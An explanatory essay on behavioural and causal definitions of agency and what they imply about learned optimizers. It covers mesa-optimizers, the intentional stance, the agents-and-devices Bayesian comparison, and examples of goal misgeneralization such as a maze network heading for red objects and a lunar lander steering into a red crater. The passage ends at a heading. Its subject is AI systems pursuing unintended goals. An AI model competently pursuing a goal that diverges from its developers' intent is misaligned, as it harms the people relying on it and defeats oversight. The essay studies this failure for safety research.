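# Behavioural and causal definitions of agency, and what they say about learned optimizers

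## The internal-search definition and the search for alternatives

Behavioural and causal definitions of agency are attempts to identify systems that pursue goals by what those systems do, or would do in other circumstances, without requiring any particular internal machinery. Philosophers have long asked which systems pursue goals, and AI safety researchers took up the question because a neural network's behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of them, until its outputs score well. The resulting system may pursue a goal of its own, and that goal may differ from whatever the training procedure scored. Finding out how often this happens requires a definition of pursuing a goal, and there is no agreement on one.

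The most influential definition, given by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, counts a system as an "optimizer" only if it searches internally over options and scores them against an objective represented inside it. Rival definitions start from behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe the field as split between researchers who estimate goals from what a system does and researchers who probe for goals in its internal states.

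### A chess network with the search removed

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network, normally has two parts. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a prediction of the result. A separate program then runs a tree search, which follows promising moves several turns deep and plays the one it has visited most often. Without the search program, the network still plays well from a single pass through its layers. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, put the network alone on the public server Lichess, where it earned ratings between about 2,100 and 2,300 depending on the time control.

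This network's moves are consistent with either of two descriptions. It may be trying to win, or it may not be trying to do anything and only be applying an enormous stock of patterns it learned in training.

Jenner and colleagues found signs of look-ahead in Leela in 2024. The network represents later moves in the line it is about to play, and disturbing those representations makes its choice of move worse. Sandmann and colleagues then read off the move the network would have chosen at each of its fifteen layers. In many puzzles with one clearly winning move, the middle layers favoured that move but the last layers replaced it, usually with a quieter one. The study collected 8,648 such positions, against 23,601 that the network solved. The look-ahead was working in the failed positions too, and in 97 per cent of them the network predicted a better result after the correct move than after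 the one it played. Shifting the network's internal activity away from the late layers' bias towards safe play recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions. Leela therefore contains something that looks like planning, along with habits that can override it. Whether it counts as an optimizer depends on how much of its play the definition requires planning to explain.

### Some vocabulary

A **policy** is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, possibly with probabilities. The bare chess network's policy gives the probability of each move in every position. The usual notation is π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. A **utility function** assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent is taken to prefer. In chess, a win might be 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0.

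A **Markov decision process** is the standard mathematical model of the setting in which a policy acts. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). Most versions add a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Chess against a fixed opponent fits the model well enough. The states are positions, and the opponent's reply supplies the randomness. An optimal policy maximizes the expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + ….

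**Inverse reinforcement learning** starts from observed behaviour and looks for rewards under which that behaviour would be optimal, whereas reinforcement learning starts from the rewards and looks for a good policy. The inferred rewards are never unique, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. This non-uniqueness causes much of the later trouble with behavioural definitions.

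The **log-likelihood** of a hypothesis measures how well it predicts a system's behaviour. It is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the hypothesis gave to the actions the system took, and a score closer to zero is better. Suppose a player makes ten moves, each chosen from thirty legal ones. The hypothesis of random play gives every move a probability of 1/30 and scores 10 × ln(1/30), about −34. A hypothesis that the player wants to win, and that gives each move played a probability of ½, scores about −7. The gap of 27 means that this sequence of moves is about 580 billion times more probable under the second hypothesis than under the first.

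A **causal graph** is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. An **intervention** forces one variable to take a value and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. For example, pushing a barometer's needle down does not cause rain, although low readings and rain go together. In the graph, the arrow runs from air pressure to the needle, so forcing the needle does not change the pressure. Interventions also give meaning to questions about agents, such as whether a chess player would move differently if checkmate lost the game.

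### The intentional stance

Most behavioural definitions derive from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways a person playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player uses the laws of nature to trace the machine's electrical states forward, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the player follows the program's instructions and assumes that the machine runs as designed. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 could already no longer be predicted in practice by either method. The player can instead work out the most rational move, given the goals of chess, the rules, and the information the machine has, and expect the machine to make it. This is the **intentional stance**, which treats the machine as a rational agent with beliefs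 and desires.

People do the same with animals. Anyone who sees a mouse with a cat at one hole and cheese at another knows which way the mouse will go, without a theory of mouse brains. Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs to the computer gives predictions where nothing else does, not that the computer really has them. Adopting the stance is a practical decision, and the same person can switch to the design stance to rewrite the program.

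Dennett went further in a later essay, "True Believers", which the forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises. There he argues that to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. A thermostat qualifies in a minimal way, and no sharp line separates it from a person. The essay also distinguishes the claim that beliefs and desires pick out a real pattern in behaviour from the claim that a matching pattern inside the brain produces it. Dennett took the first claim as established but thought the second could reasonably be doubted, whereas the internal-search definition requires the matching internal pattern.

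### What the internal-search definition requires

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on some objective function, which must be "explicitly represented within the system". The space may consist of possibilities such as outputs, policies, plans or strategies. They state that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it physically runs, and that its inputs and outputs alone cannot make it one. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm; the optimizer is the person who searched through possible designs for something that would hold water. Similarly, training optimizes an ordinary image classifier for low error, but the classifier does not, in general, optimize anything itself. TreeQN, a game-playing network whose designers built a tree search into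 its computation, is an optimizer under this definition.

A learned optimizer is what results when training, without anybody having designed the search, finds a network that performs one. The paper's word for it is "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word for "below", as the opposite of "meta". The training procedure is then the base optimizer, with a base objective such as expected reward, and the objective that the trained network uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. The two can differ. In the paper's example, training rewards a system for reaching doors in a maze:

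O_base = 1 if the system reached a door, 0 otherwise.

All the doors in training happen to be red, so a second objective fits the training record equally well:

O_alt = 1 if the system reached something red, 0 otherwise.

In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, a system that learned O_alt will navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors. The task of preventing this is called inner alignment. Outer alignment is the separate task of choosing a base objective that captures what the programmers wanted.

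Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which is the one the system's behaviour appears to optimize, or more exactly the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Only an optimizer has a mesa-objective. Every system has a behavioral objective, even a bottle cap, because one can always write down a function that gives 1 if the system does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. Knowing that a bottle cap optimizes such a function is not useful, and Hubinger and colleagues expected a system's behavioral objective to be worth knowing mainly when a real search produces its behaviour.

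*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still introduces a mesa-optimizer as a model that itself performs an optimization, for example by planning to find a good answer rather than memorising one for each situation. It applies the idea to next-word prediction as well as to reinforcement learning.

### The case for looking inside

One part of the case is that training has reason to produce search. Simple rules suffice for perfect tic-tac-toe, so a network that plays it has no use for search. Chess has too many positions for that. Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model of the difference. Suppose an environment contains N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit is enough to cut the set of candidate policies in half. It can spend f(x) bits on building a system that then contributes x bits of search of its own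 in whatever situation it meets. The remainder goes into tuning fixed rules, and the N situations have to share it. Each situation therefore receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits altogether, and the best x is the one that maximises this sum. As N grows, the share from fixed rules shrinks and x does not. To put illustrative numbers on it, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With 10 situations the best x is 5, beside nearly 1,000 bits from fixed rules. With 100 situations it is 50, beside 75. With 200 it is 100, and nothing is left for fixed rules at all. The model assumes that the situations have nothing in common and that a searcher costs the same to build whatever the environment, which are large assumptions, as the paper grants. But it does give a reason to expect search where surroundings vary a lot.

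Compression supports the same conclusion. A turn-by-turn route through one long maze takes many words to write down, while a general method for solving mazes is short. A training procedure that favours short descriptions might therefore find the general method even if it uses only that one maze.

However, search uses computation every time the system acts. Hubinger and colleagues expected any penalty on running time to work against learned optimizers, and they noted that tuned heuristics look preferable where developers spend far more on training a model than on running it. The forum post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that, on a fixed budget, memory and computation used for search can't be used to improve the policy, and that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, does not favour short programs nearly strongly enough to make up for the loss. The post allows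 for other kinds of inner optimization that don't use search.

Hubinger gave a different reason in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. Researchers want to know how likely a given training process is to produce an optimizer. Many networks can reach the same score in training, and which one emerges depends on the process's inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies, for example towards simplicity. To judge whether those biases favour optimizers, researchers need to know how simple an optimizer is, and therefore what it looks like inside. Calling a system "well described as an optimizer" doesn't specify any internal structure they could measure. Hubinger thought the behavioural approach made this particular question much harder to study, though he didn't think the approach was mistaken.

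Filan objected that behaviour should be easier to predict than internals, since gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour and hardly anyone can say what goes on inside a network. Hubinger agreed with the premises but replied that behaviour in training leaves too many possibilities for how a network will behave in new situations. His example was a network trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. In larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle, the network may get lost. If it does not, it may head for the exit or for the arrow, and its behaviour in training is consistent with both.

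This shows that behaviour *in training* is not enough to distinguish the two networks. It does not show that behaviour in general is not enough, since the networks behave differently in the larger maze. The example also does not separate search from heuristics, because a network that does no search could have learned to go to green arrows too. A definition that includes what a system would do in mazes it has never encountered avoids the argument, at least in principle, though anyone applying it still has to find out what the system would do.

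The better argument for the mechanistic side is probably that it helps predict where a description will fail. "This system acts as if it wanted X" doesn't explain why the description holds or show where it will stop holding. If the system computes an estimate of X and chooses by it, an engineer can at least expect failures where the estimate is wrong or does not determine the choice. The last layers of the chess network are an example of the second kind. This advantage is limited because a system that plans with a picture of the world learned in training will plan badly wherever that picture is wrong. Its internal objective can therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in new surroundings.

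Hubinger illustrated the gap between the two objectives with OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. Its behavioral objective was clearly to win. His guess on AXRP was that inside it was mostly a "grab bag of heuristics", which gradient descent had selected because together they won games, and that it had no very coherent internal objective. He granted that reading an objective off the internals can also go wrong. Filan described a maze program in which a variable named "my_utility" holds the length of the path and another named "my_maximizer" holds, by a programmer's mistake, a function that minimises. The program therefore finds short paths, but someone who could see only the names would conclude that its objective was to find long ones. For Hubinger the true objective is the negative of the labelled one, and recovering it takes tools that reveal what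 a network computes. In 2021 he had no such tools for large networks, and he said he had no idea how often trained networks met his definition.

### Selection and control

Within months of the paper's publication, the researcher Abram Demski objected that it covered only one of two things people mean by optimization. His post *Selection vs Control* (2019) calls them selection and control. A selection process can try any element of its search space, learn how good it is, and then try another, and only the final choice matters. One example is a program that tests thousands of antenna designs and keeps the best. A control process gets a single run, and every step affects both the result and what remains possible afterwards. A heat-seeking missile, for example, reads its sensors and moves its fins, but cannot go back and try a different turn.

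The internal-search definition includes selectors and excludes controllers that have no selector inside them. Demski used a series of cases to show what it leaves out. A bottle cap has essentially no sensors or moving parts. A thermostat senses, compares and corrects. A plant is something like a very complicated thermostat; it achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings, though no part of it represents a target. A guided missile may even use a simple model of the world to track its target, yet steer by formula without comparing options. If so, it has no goal in the definition's sense. The definition applies only to the last case, a chess program that considers a great many moves and evaluates each. Demski thought that things become agent-like earlier in the series.

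He did not call the definition wrong. People who build powerful controllers usually do it by putting a search inside, so selectors and controllers overlap where it matters most. He also suspected that they fail differently. A misaligned controller with no search might do serious damage, but it would not plan a betrayal in advance. Under his distinction, whether something is a selector depends on its internal workings, specifically its options and how it evaluates them, while whether it is a controller depends on how effectively it steers, whatever its workings.

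A commenter on the post proposed that internal search is just a special case of steering the world, as seen from outside. Another disagreed, and seems to be right, because a system can search through plans in a mistaken model of the world and steer nothing. If so, the internal-search definition is too narrow for some purposes and too broad for others. "Risks from Learned Optimization" assumes that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but says in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

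### Misaligned goals without search

Matthew Barnett's *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) argued that the internal-search definition leaves out systems that could still pose a risk. Humans are supposed to be the model case of a learned optimizer, with evolution as the training procedure, but on Barnett's reading the definition excludes them. When people walk about, look for food or do their jobs, they weigh three or four alternatives at most, after heuristics have narrowed the options, and there is little sign of an explicit function that scores what remains. His other case was a small network trained to move around a maze with keys and chests. It learns to go to the nearest key, which in training is a good proxy for reward. It can do this by following the wall until it sees a key and then going to it, which involves hardly any search, yet the learned goal can still differ from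 the intended one. Barnett preferred the term "malign generalization", which covers cases where a system trained for one thing brings about another in use, with results so bad that its makers would rather it had failed completely.

One reply was that people do optimize explicitly some of the time, as when they work out how to get out of debt, and that this may be enough. The commenter imagined a prison with three inmates. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol would walk out through an open door but makes no plans. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on his escape. If the prison has five layers of security, each 90 per cent reliable, Carol stays in with a probability of 99.999 per cent. Bob, like Alice, will sooner or later arrange for all five to fail together. So a prison architect should class him with Alice, even though a psychologist would class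 him with Carol. This is a good answer to the complaint about humans, but it doesn't apply to the network that goes to keys, because that network never optimizes explicitly.

A co-author of the 2019 paper wrote in the thread that it unfortunately tangles two claims. The first is that agents are well described as optimizers, which he was happy to drop. The second is that agents' goals will in general differ from the criterion that selected them, whatever the right description of agents turns out to be. He wanted to keep this second claim and pointed out that it makes sense even under the intentional stance. The researcher Rohin Shah sorted the possible worries into three levels. At the most general level, a system generalises badly in some arbitrary way. At the middle level, it makes sense to call the system goal-directed, as the intentional stance would, and its goal differs from the one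 in training. At the most specific level, the system contains an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. Shah thought readers of the paper came away worrying about the most specific level and ought to worry about the middle one. The choice matters in practice because a safety method that works by finding the objective inside a network will fail if the network doesn't contain one.

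The decision theorist Wei Dai wanted a realistic example, and Barnett supplied one in *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020). A simulated lunar lander trains on landing pads that are always red, although the real marker of a pad is a pair of flags. It learns a short list of cases, and nothing in the list compares options. If red ground lies to the left, the lander runs its left thruster at 45 per cent and its right at 50. If red ground lies to the right, it does the reverse, and if red ground is directly below, it runs both at 35. If it is then sent somewhere with a red crater and a blue pad, it steers competently into the crater.

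Hubinger answered that this looked to him like optimization with an objective that switches from case to case, and that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would still need optimization, though he remained "pretty uncertain" about that. Barnett objected to the first point that if an objective may have as many special cases as the behaviour it is meant to explain, then even a pocket calculator maximises the probability of displaying what it displays. He partly agreed with the second point, since the more capable agents he went on to imagine call subroutines that prove theorems or plan routes, and those surely search. But he denied that the misaligned goal had to be located in the search. A list of cases outside the search could direct it, however capable, toward the wrong goal.

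Later work mostly followed Shah's advice in practice. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the failure as a system competently pursuing an unintended goal, without the structural assumptions of the 2019 paper, and gives examples from trained systems. This is enough to recognise such failures when they happen, but it does not give a general account of when a system has a goal.

### Two kinds of goal-directedness

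Mark Xu, who worked under Hubinger's guidance, tried to compare the behavioural and mechanistic notions in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021). He began with an analogy to finite automata, which are simple machines that read symbols and move between states. An automaton is deterministic if each symbol leads to exactly one next state, and nondeterministic if a symbol may lead to several. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts exactly the same inputs, so observing inputs and outputs cannot prove that a machine is nondeterministic. But the deterministic version usually needs exponentially more states. Xu therefore calls a machine behaviourally nondeterministic to the extent that describing it that way is simpler, and mechanistically nondeterministic if its internal transitions branch. A deterministic machine built to imitate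 a nondeterministic one is behaviourally but not mechanistically nondeterministic.

He then took five properties of goal-directed systems from Shah's summary of a literature review by Adam Shimi and looked for the internal counterpart of each.

| Property | Judged by behaviour | Judged by mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted goals | The set of admissible goals is small enough to exclude vacuous ones | The parts of the system that make up its goal are compact |
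| Explanation | Ascribing a goal improves predictions of what the system does | Ascribing a goal improves predictions of its internal structure |
| Generalisation | The system adapts to changed surroundings and keeps pursuing the goal | The optimization process can achieve the goal in many surroundings |
| Far-sightedness | The system takes long-term consequences into account | No counterpart |
| Efficiency | The system achieves its goal efficiently | The system pursues its goal efficiently |

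The right-hand side omits far-sightedness because a system that cares about tomorrow and one that cares about the next century may differ internally only in the value of one discount factor. In Xu's view, a far-sighted agent is more dangerous but no more goal-directed.

The mechanistic column is stricter than it looks, because it requires a goal that is separate from the process pursuing it. The lunar lander has no such separation. Xu conjectured that systems which pass the behavioural tests will also pass the mechanistic ones, under conditions such as sufficiently complicated goals and sufficiently diverse surroundings. He also noted the obvious worry that a large enough bundle of heuristics might pass the behavioural tests without any search.

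The first row matters most to anyone who wants to define agency from the outside. Without some restriction on goals, a bottle cap counts as an agent whose goal is to behave like a bottle cap, and every brick counts as an agent for the same reason. Xu's analogy suggests a possible remedy. He counts a machine as nondeterministic when that is the *simpler* description of what it does. A definition of agency could similarly allow any goal but penalize complexity. Describing a bottle cap's behaviour as a goal takes at least as many words as describing it directly, so the goal-based description is no simpler.

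## Agents and devices: comparing two descriptions by Bayes' rule

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this remedy into a calculation. An observer can describe any system as a device, which follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which has a goal. The observer predicts an agent's outputs by working out what would achieve its goal. Orseau and colleagues compute how probable the observed behaviour is under each kind of description, then use Bayes' rule to get the probability that the system is an agent.

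Orseau and colleagues start from Dennett's examples. Newton's laws give the path of a falling stone directly, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the shape of its path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because a rule about when to start heating takes about as long to state as a goal of staying near the set temperature. Caspar Oesterheld had already combined Dennett's stance with Bayes' theorem for cellular automata in 2016. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that he did not consider specific models of behaviour, and Orseau and colleagues supplied one.

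### The two mixtures

The observer sees a sequence of inputs and outputs but doesn't know which rule or goal lies behind it. Each kind of description therefore enters the calculation as a mixture, which is a weighted average over many candidates. For devices it is

M_d = Σ w_d × P(actions | observations, d),

where d runs over the candidate rules and the weights w_d add up to 1.

For agents, the candidates are utility functions. To predict behaviour from a utility function, the observer must also assume how competently the system pursues it. Orseau and colleagues first compute the best action or actions at every step for each utility function. They then assume that the system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, choosing uniformly within each group. Since the observer doesn't know the error rate ε, Orseau and colleagues average over all values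 from 0 to 1.

The average has a closed form. Let T be the number of steps, T⁺ the number on which the system took a best action, A the number of available actions, and b_k the number of equally good best actions at step k. The likelihood of the behaviour under goal u is

π_u = 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, T⁺) × ∏ 1/b_k × ∏ 1/(A − b_k).

C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. The first product runs over the steps with a best action and the second over the remaining steps. The agent mixture is the weighted sum over goals, M_g = Σ w_u π_u.

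Agents and devices each start with a probability of one half, so Bayes' rule reduces to

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

In the experiments, a device reacts only to its context, which consists of its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Each context has its own fixed probabilities for the possible actions, and the observer starts with no idea what they are. If n(c) is the number of visits to context c, and n(c, i) the number of times the system took action i there, averaging evenly over all possible probabilities gives

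M_d = ∏_c [ (A − 1)! × ∏_i n(c, i)! / (n(c) + A − 1)! ].

### A ten-step example

Suppose there are four actions and four goals with equal weights, and a system takes ten steps, each of which is the single best action for the first goal. The factor for the goal is 1/4. The factor for the error rate is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on up to 10/11 at the tenth, because each correct step raises the estimate of the system's competence. These ten fractions multiply to 1/11, and multiplying by 1/4 gives an agent likelihood of about 1/44. The other three goals add a negligible amount if the steps are wrong for them, and more if their best routes overlap with the first goal's.

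The device likelihood depends on how many contexts the route passes through. If all ten steps are identical and happen in one context, the factors are 1/4, 2/5, 3/6 and so on up to 10/13, which multiply to 1/286. If the route passes through five contexts, with two identical actions in each, every context contributes 1/4 × 2/5 = 1/10 and the likelihood is 1/100,000. The odds in favour of "agent" are 6.5 to 1 in the first case and almost 2,300 to 1 in the second.

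The agent likelihood is 1/44 in both cases. A complicated route to a simple goal doesn't lower it, because the goal and a map of the surroundings already imply every turn. The device description needs an addition to its rule for each new context. Its likelihood is lower still if the route requires different actions in the same context, because two visits with different actions contribute a factor of 1/20, instead of the 1/10 for matching actions.

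The comparison can also favour the device description. Suppose the ten steps go round a small circle, visiting each of four contexts two or three times, with the same action on every visit to a given context. The device likelihood is then 1/40,000. If, for any given goal, half the steps are the single best action and half are wrong, the agent likelihood is 1/(11 × 252 × 3⁵), or about 1/674,000. The likelihood ratio is about 17 to 1 in favour of the device description.

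The agent description uses the whole map and a complete solution of the route-finding problem, neither of which counts towards its length, whereas the device description uses only the cell in front and the last move.

### What happened in the gridworld

Orseau and colleagues built a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. The experimenter could make a triangle follow any sequence of moves up, down, left or right. Six kinds of cell and four possible last moves give 24 contexts, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) deterministic device rules. The table gives negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better. A difference of x between the two columns means odds of eˣ to 1.

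| Path | Device | Agent | Better description, with approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, 940 to 1 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, 98,000 to 1 |
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, 290 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, 110 billion to 1 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 12 to 1 |
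| Change of goal, switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, 700 trillion to 1 |
| Change of goal, no switching | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device, 1 trillion to 1 |

Two of the posteriors printed in the paper don't match the likelihoods beside them. For the circling run, the negative log-posterior of "agent" should be 19.47, but the paper has 19.40. For the wall-following run, it should be 25.46, but the paper has 17.24, which would mean odds of about 31 million to 1 against "agent" instead of 110 billion to 1. Neither error changes which description is more probable, and the posteriors for the other runs match their likelihoods.

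The slow route is the best evidence that the method doesn't require perfect behaviour. The triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, yet the odds for "agent" are higher than on the direct route because a longer path provides more evidence. Sixty-six random moves would score about 91.5, so the agent description improves on chance by 19 and the device description by only 8.

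In the random run, both descriptions do worse than chance, which would score 138.6. The method still gives "device" a probability of 92 per cent because it compares only the two mixtures. A result of "device" can therefore mean that a simple rule explains the behaviour, as with the circling triangle, or that both descriptions explain it poorly and goals do slightly worse.

The wall-following triangle is the one an observer is most likely to describe in terms of goals, since it seems to want to avoid walls. That goal was not on the list of four, but it probably wouldn't have helped much. In most places several moves avoid a wall, and the goal doesn't favour any of them, whereas the rule "turn right at a wall" specifies the exact next move.

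### Letting an agent change its mind

In the goal-switching run, the triangle set off towards one balloon, turned round before reaching it and went to the green one. No single goal explains this path well, so the device description comes out far more probable if agents have to keep one goal throughout. Orseau and colleagues therefore also tried a mixture in which, at step t, the system has a probability of 1/(t + 1) of redrawing its goal from the list. They borrowed this technique from data compression. It didn't combine well with the exact average over ε, so they used 50 evenly spaced error rates instead.

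The penalty for allowing switches is small. It is at most ln(t + 1) if the system never switches, and each actual switch adds about ln(t + 1) + ln 4, which is roughly 5 at step 40. Allowing switches improved the agent's score by 62 and changed the verdict from "device" to "agent". That verdict seems right for a person who sets off for the shop and then remembers the post office. But Orseau and colleagues allowed only agents to switch. They didn't test a device that could switch between rules, which might have improved as well.

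The same run shows that an observer using this method can be sure that a system is an agent without being sure of its goal. Between steps 3 and 19 the path ruled out the magenta balloon but left the other three about equally likely. The same can happen with the maze network trained only on red doors. Its two candidate goals can together raise the probability of "agent" close to 1 even though the observer cannot tell which goal will govern the network's later behaviour.

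Orseau and colleagues picked these test cases themselves and judged success by whether the verdicts looked sensible. They said that comparing the verdicts with human judgements would be informative, but they had not done so.

### Every computable device

A list of 24 contexts covers only a narrow class of devices, so for the general case Orseau and colleagues use Solomonoff's universal prior, which includes every computable rule. A rule whose shortest program is ℓ bits long gets a weight of about 2^−ℓ. If some program d* describes the system correctly, the device mixture's total loss exceeds that of d* by at most the length of d* in bits, however long the observation lasts. The universal prior formalizes the preference for shorter explanations, but it cannot be computed exactly.

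It also causes a problem for the distinction between agents and devices. There is a program that takes any goal as input, works out the best actions and mostly takes them. Suppose this interpreter is c bits long. Anyone who wants to describe an agent with an ℓ-bit goal as a device can write down the interpreter followed by the goal, for c + ℓ bits in all. The device mixture therefore contains a copy of every agent, and

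M_d ≥ 2^−c × M_g.

The odds in favour of "agent" can never exceed 2^c to 1, no matter how much goal-directed behaviour the observer records. The cap may be high, since even a 100-bit interpreter allows odds of about 10³⁰ to 1, but it depends on the programming language rather than on the system being observed.

The device description's advantage has no similar limit as long as goals come from a short list. Suppose a system errs on one step in a hundred, and its errors follow a fixed pattern. The agent description models the errors as random, which with four actions adds about a tenth of a bit per step to its length. If the interpreter and the pattern together take 1,000 bits, the device description overtakes the agent description after about 10,000 steps. Errors without any pattern don't have this effect, because both descriptions must model them as random. Most real systems have systematic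 faults, so an observer who watches for long enough will tend to call them devices.

If goals also get a universal prior, the trick works in reverse. Any deterministic rule can be turned into the goal of doing what the rule prescribes, using a fixed number of extra bits, just as a bottle cap can be given the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. The two kinds of description then stay within a constant number of bits of each other, however much data there is.

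Orseau and colleagues suggest using the speed prior to address this problem. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2002, and Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016) studied it further in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*. It penalizes a program for running time as well as length. An interpreter that has to plan may run for a very long time, so it gets little weight and no longer limits the agent's advantage much. But this overcorrects, because the prior penalizes devices for their computing time without penalizing agents for their planning. If any device can be rewritten as an agent, every system may then start to look like an agent.

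The fix is to penalize goals more heavily, for example by giving an ℓ-bit goal a weight of 2^−2ℓ. A 20-bit goal then counts as 40 bits, which is a small penalty if it explains thousands of actions. A 1,000-bit rule written as a goal counts as at least 2,000 bits, so it is usually better to describe the rule directly. Orseau and colleagues don't derive the factor of two.

### AlphaGo's policy network

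AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, combined a tree search with a policy network that proposed moves. The policy network can play at a high level without the search. Orseau and colleagues say the network strongly invites the intentional stance, even though it only reacts to the current position. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the intentional description, that it wants to win at Go, takes only a few words.

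Under the compression criterion, any network whose behaviour follows from a short goal is an agent, and an observer can establish this without examining the network's internals. Such a network is an agent under the internal-search definition only if it also contains a search of its own. The choice of definition therefore affects estimates of how common learned optimizers are.

But this verdict rests on an informal argument, and Orseau and colleagues didn't run the calculation. First, a program that searches the whole game tree of Go is short, although it would never finish, so with a universal prior the network also has a short device description. The verdict therefore depends on penalizing computing time. Second, applying the formula requires knowing which moves are best, and in most Go positions nobody does.

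Which description is better also depends on the amount of data. Suppose that 50 of the 200 legal moves in a position keep a won game won. The hypothesis that the network wants to win gives each of those moves a probability of about 1/50. This is four times better than chance, but it leaves almost 6 bits of uncertainty about every move. The weights leave no uncertainty if the network always plays its top choice. If they take 100 million bits to write down, they become the better description after about 18 million moves. These numbers are made up, but in general "it wants to win" is the best short summary of a modest number of games, and the full list of weights becomes the better description once there are enough games.

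Daniel Filan raises a related worry in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which rejects definitions on which an optimizer is something people can't usefully predict mechanically. Such definitions fail as soon as people have the source code. Anyone with AlphaGo's weights, for example, can run the network and see the next move. Having the weights doesn't make them any shorter, so Orseau and colleagues' scheme avoids this objection, but only if the prior measures description length. They also allow priors that reflect the observer's background knowledge, and an observer who already knows the weights would then have good reason to answer "device".

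### Attempts at larger systems

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, observed that Orseau and colleagues had tested their method only in small gridworlds, and tried to make the comparison easier to compute. In place of the agent mixture they drew reward functions at random and took policies that were optimal or nearly optimal for them. In place of the device mixture they drew policies at random. A policy π is goal-directed to the extent that the first procedure is more likely to produce it:

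G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

They trained a classifier to guess which procedure had produced a policy, instead of computing either probability. If the classifier gives the first procedure probability p, the ratio is p/(1 − p).

The classifier had some success on 10,000 generated environments with ten states, four actions and the option of staying put in every state. Its most useful feature was whether a policy stayed put, which random policies did more often. In environments with less structure, the optimal policies for random rewards were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so a classifier had nothing to distinguish them by. Rewarding only a few transitions, as a stand-in for simple goals, did not make the spread less even. Every policy is optimal for some reward, so we learn little from a policy's being optimal unless some rewards are more plausible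 than others.

In a simulated taxi test, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of a policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. They also applied a version of the method to a language model, where a classifier used internal activations to distinguish models fine-tuned on one random token per text from models fine-tuned on all tokens. This shows that the classifier can detect a difference in training, but not that it can detect a goal. No one has yet shown that the comparison works on a large network.

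### Systems with very few possible behaviours

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make two objections to compression as a criterion for agency. The first applies to simple settings. If a system only ever decides one binary variable, its policy already has a very short description, and describing the system by a goal can't be shorter.

After one choice between two actions, the formulas give a likelihood of 1/2 for both the device and the agent, whether the choice was right or wrong for the goal. The probability of "agent" therefore does not change.

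Repeating the trials adds only limited evidence that a system is an agent. Suppose a mouse finds cheese on the left in five trials and on the right in five, and goes to it every time. If cheese is the only candidate goal, the agent likelihood is 1/11 and the device likelihood is 1/36, so the odds favour "agent" by 3.3 to 1. After a hundred trials, the odds are about 26 to 1. This gain comes from a quirk of the device formula, which estimates a separate set of probabilities for each context, while the agent formula has a single error rate. If devices also get a single error rate, and the observer gives equal weight to the four possible rules (always left, always right, towards the cheese, away from it), the odds for "agent" never exceed 2 to 1, however many trials there are.

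The objection is therefore correct. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by comparing the goal with chance instead of with a device, so a mouse that makes a single choice and always goes to the cheese scores above zero. The objection matters less for large neural networks, which have many possible behaviours. But it shows that "agent" in the agents-and-devices scheme means something like "agent whose behaviour is complicated enough for a goal to be a useful summary", which is narrower than the ordinary meaning.

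### The rock in the pipe

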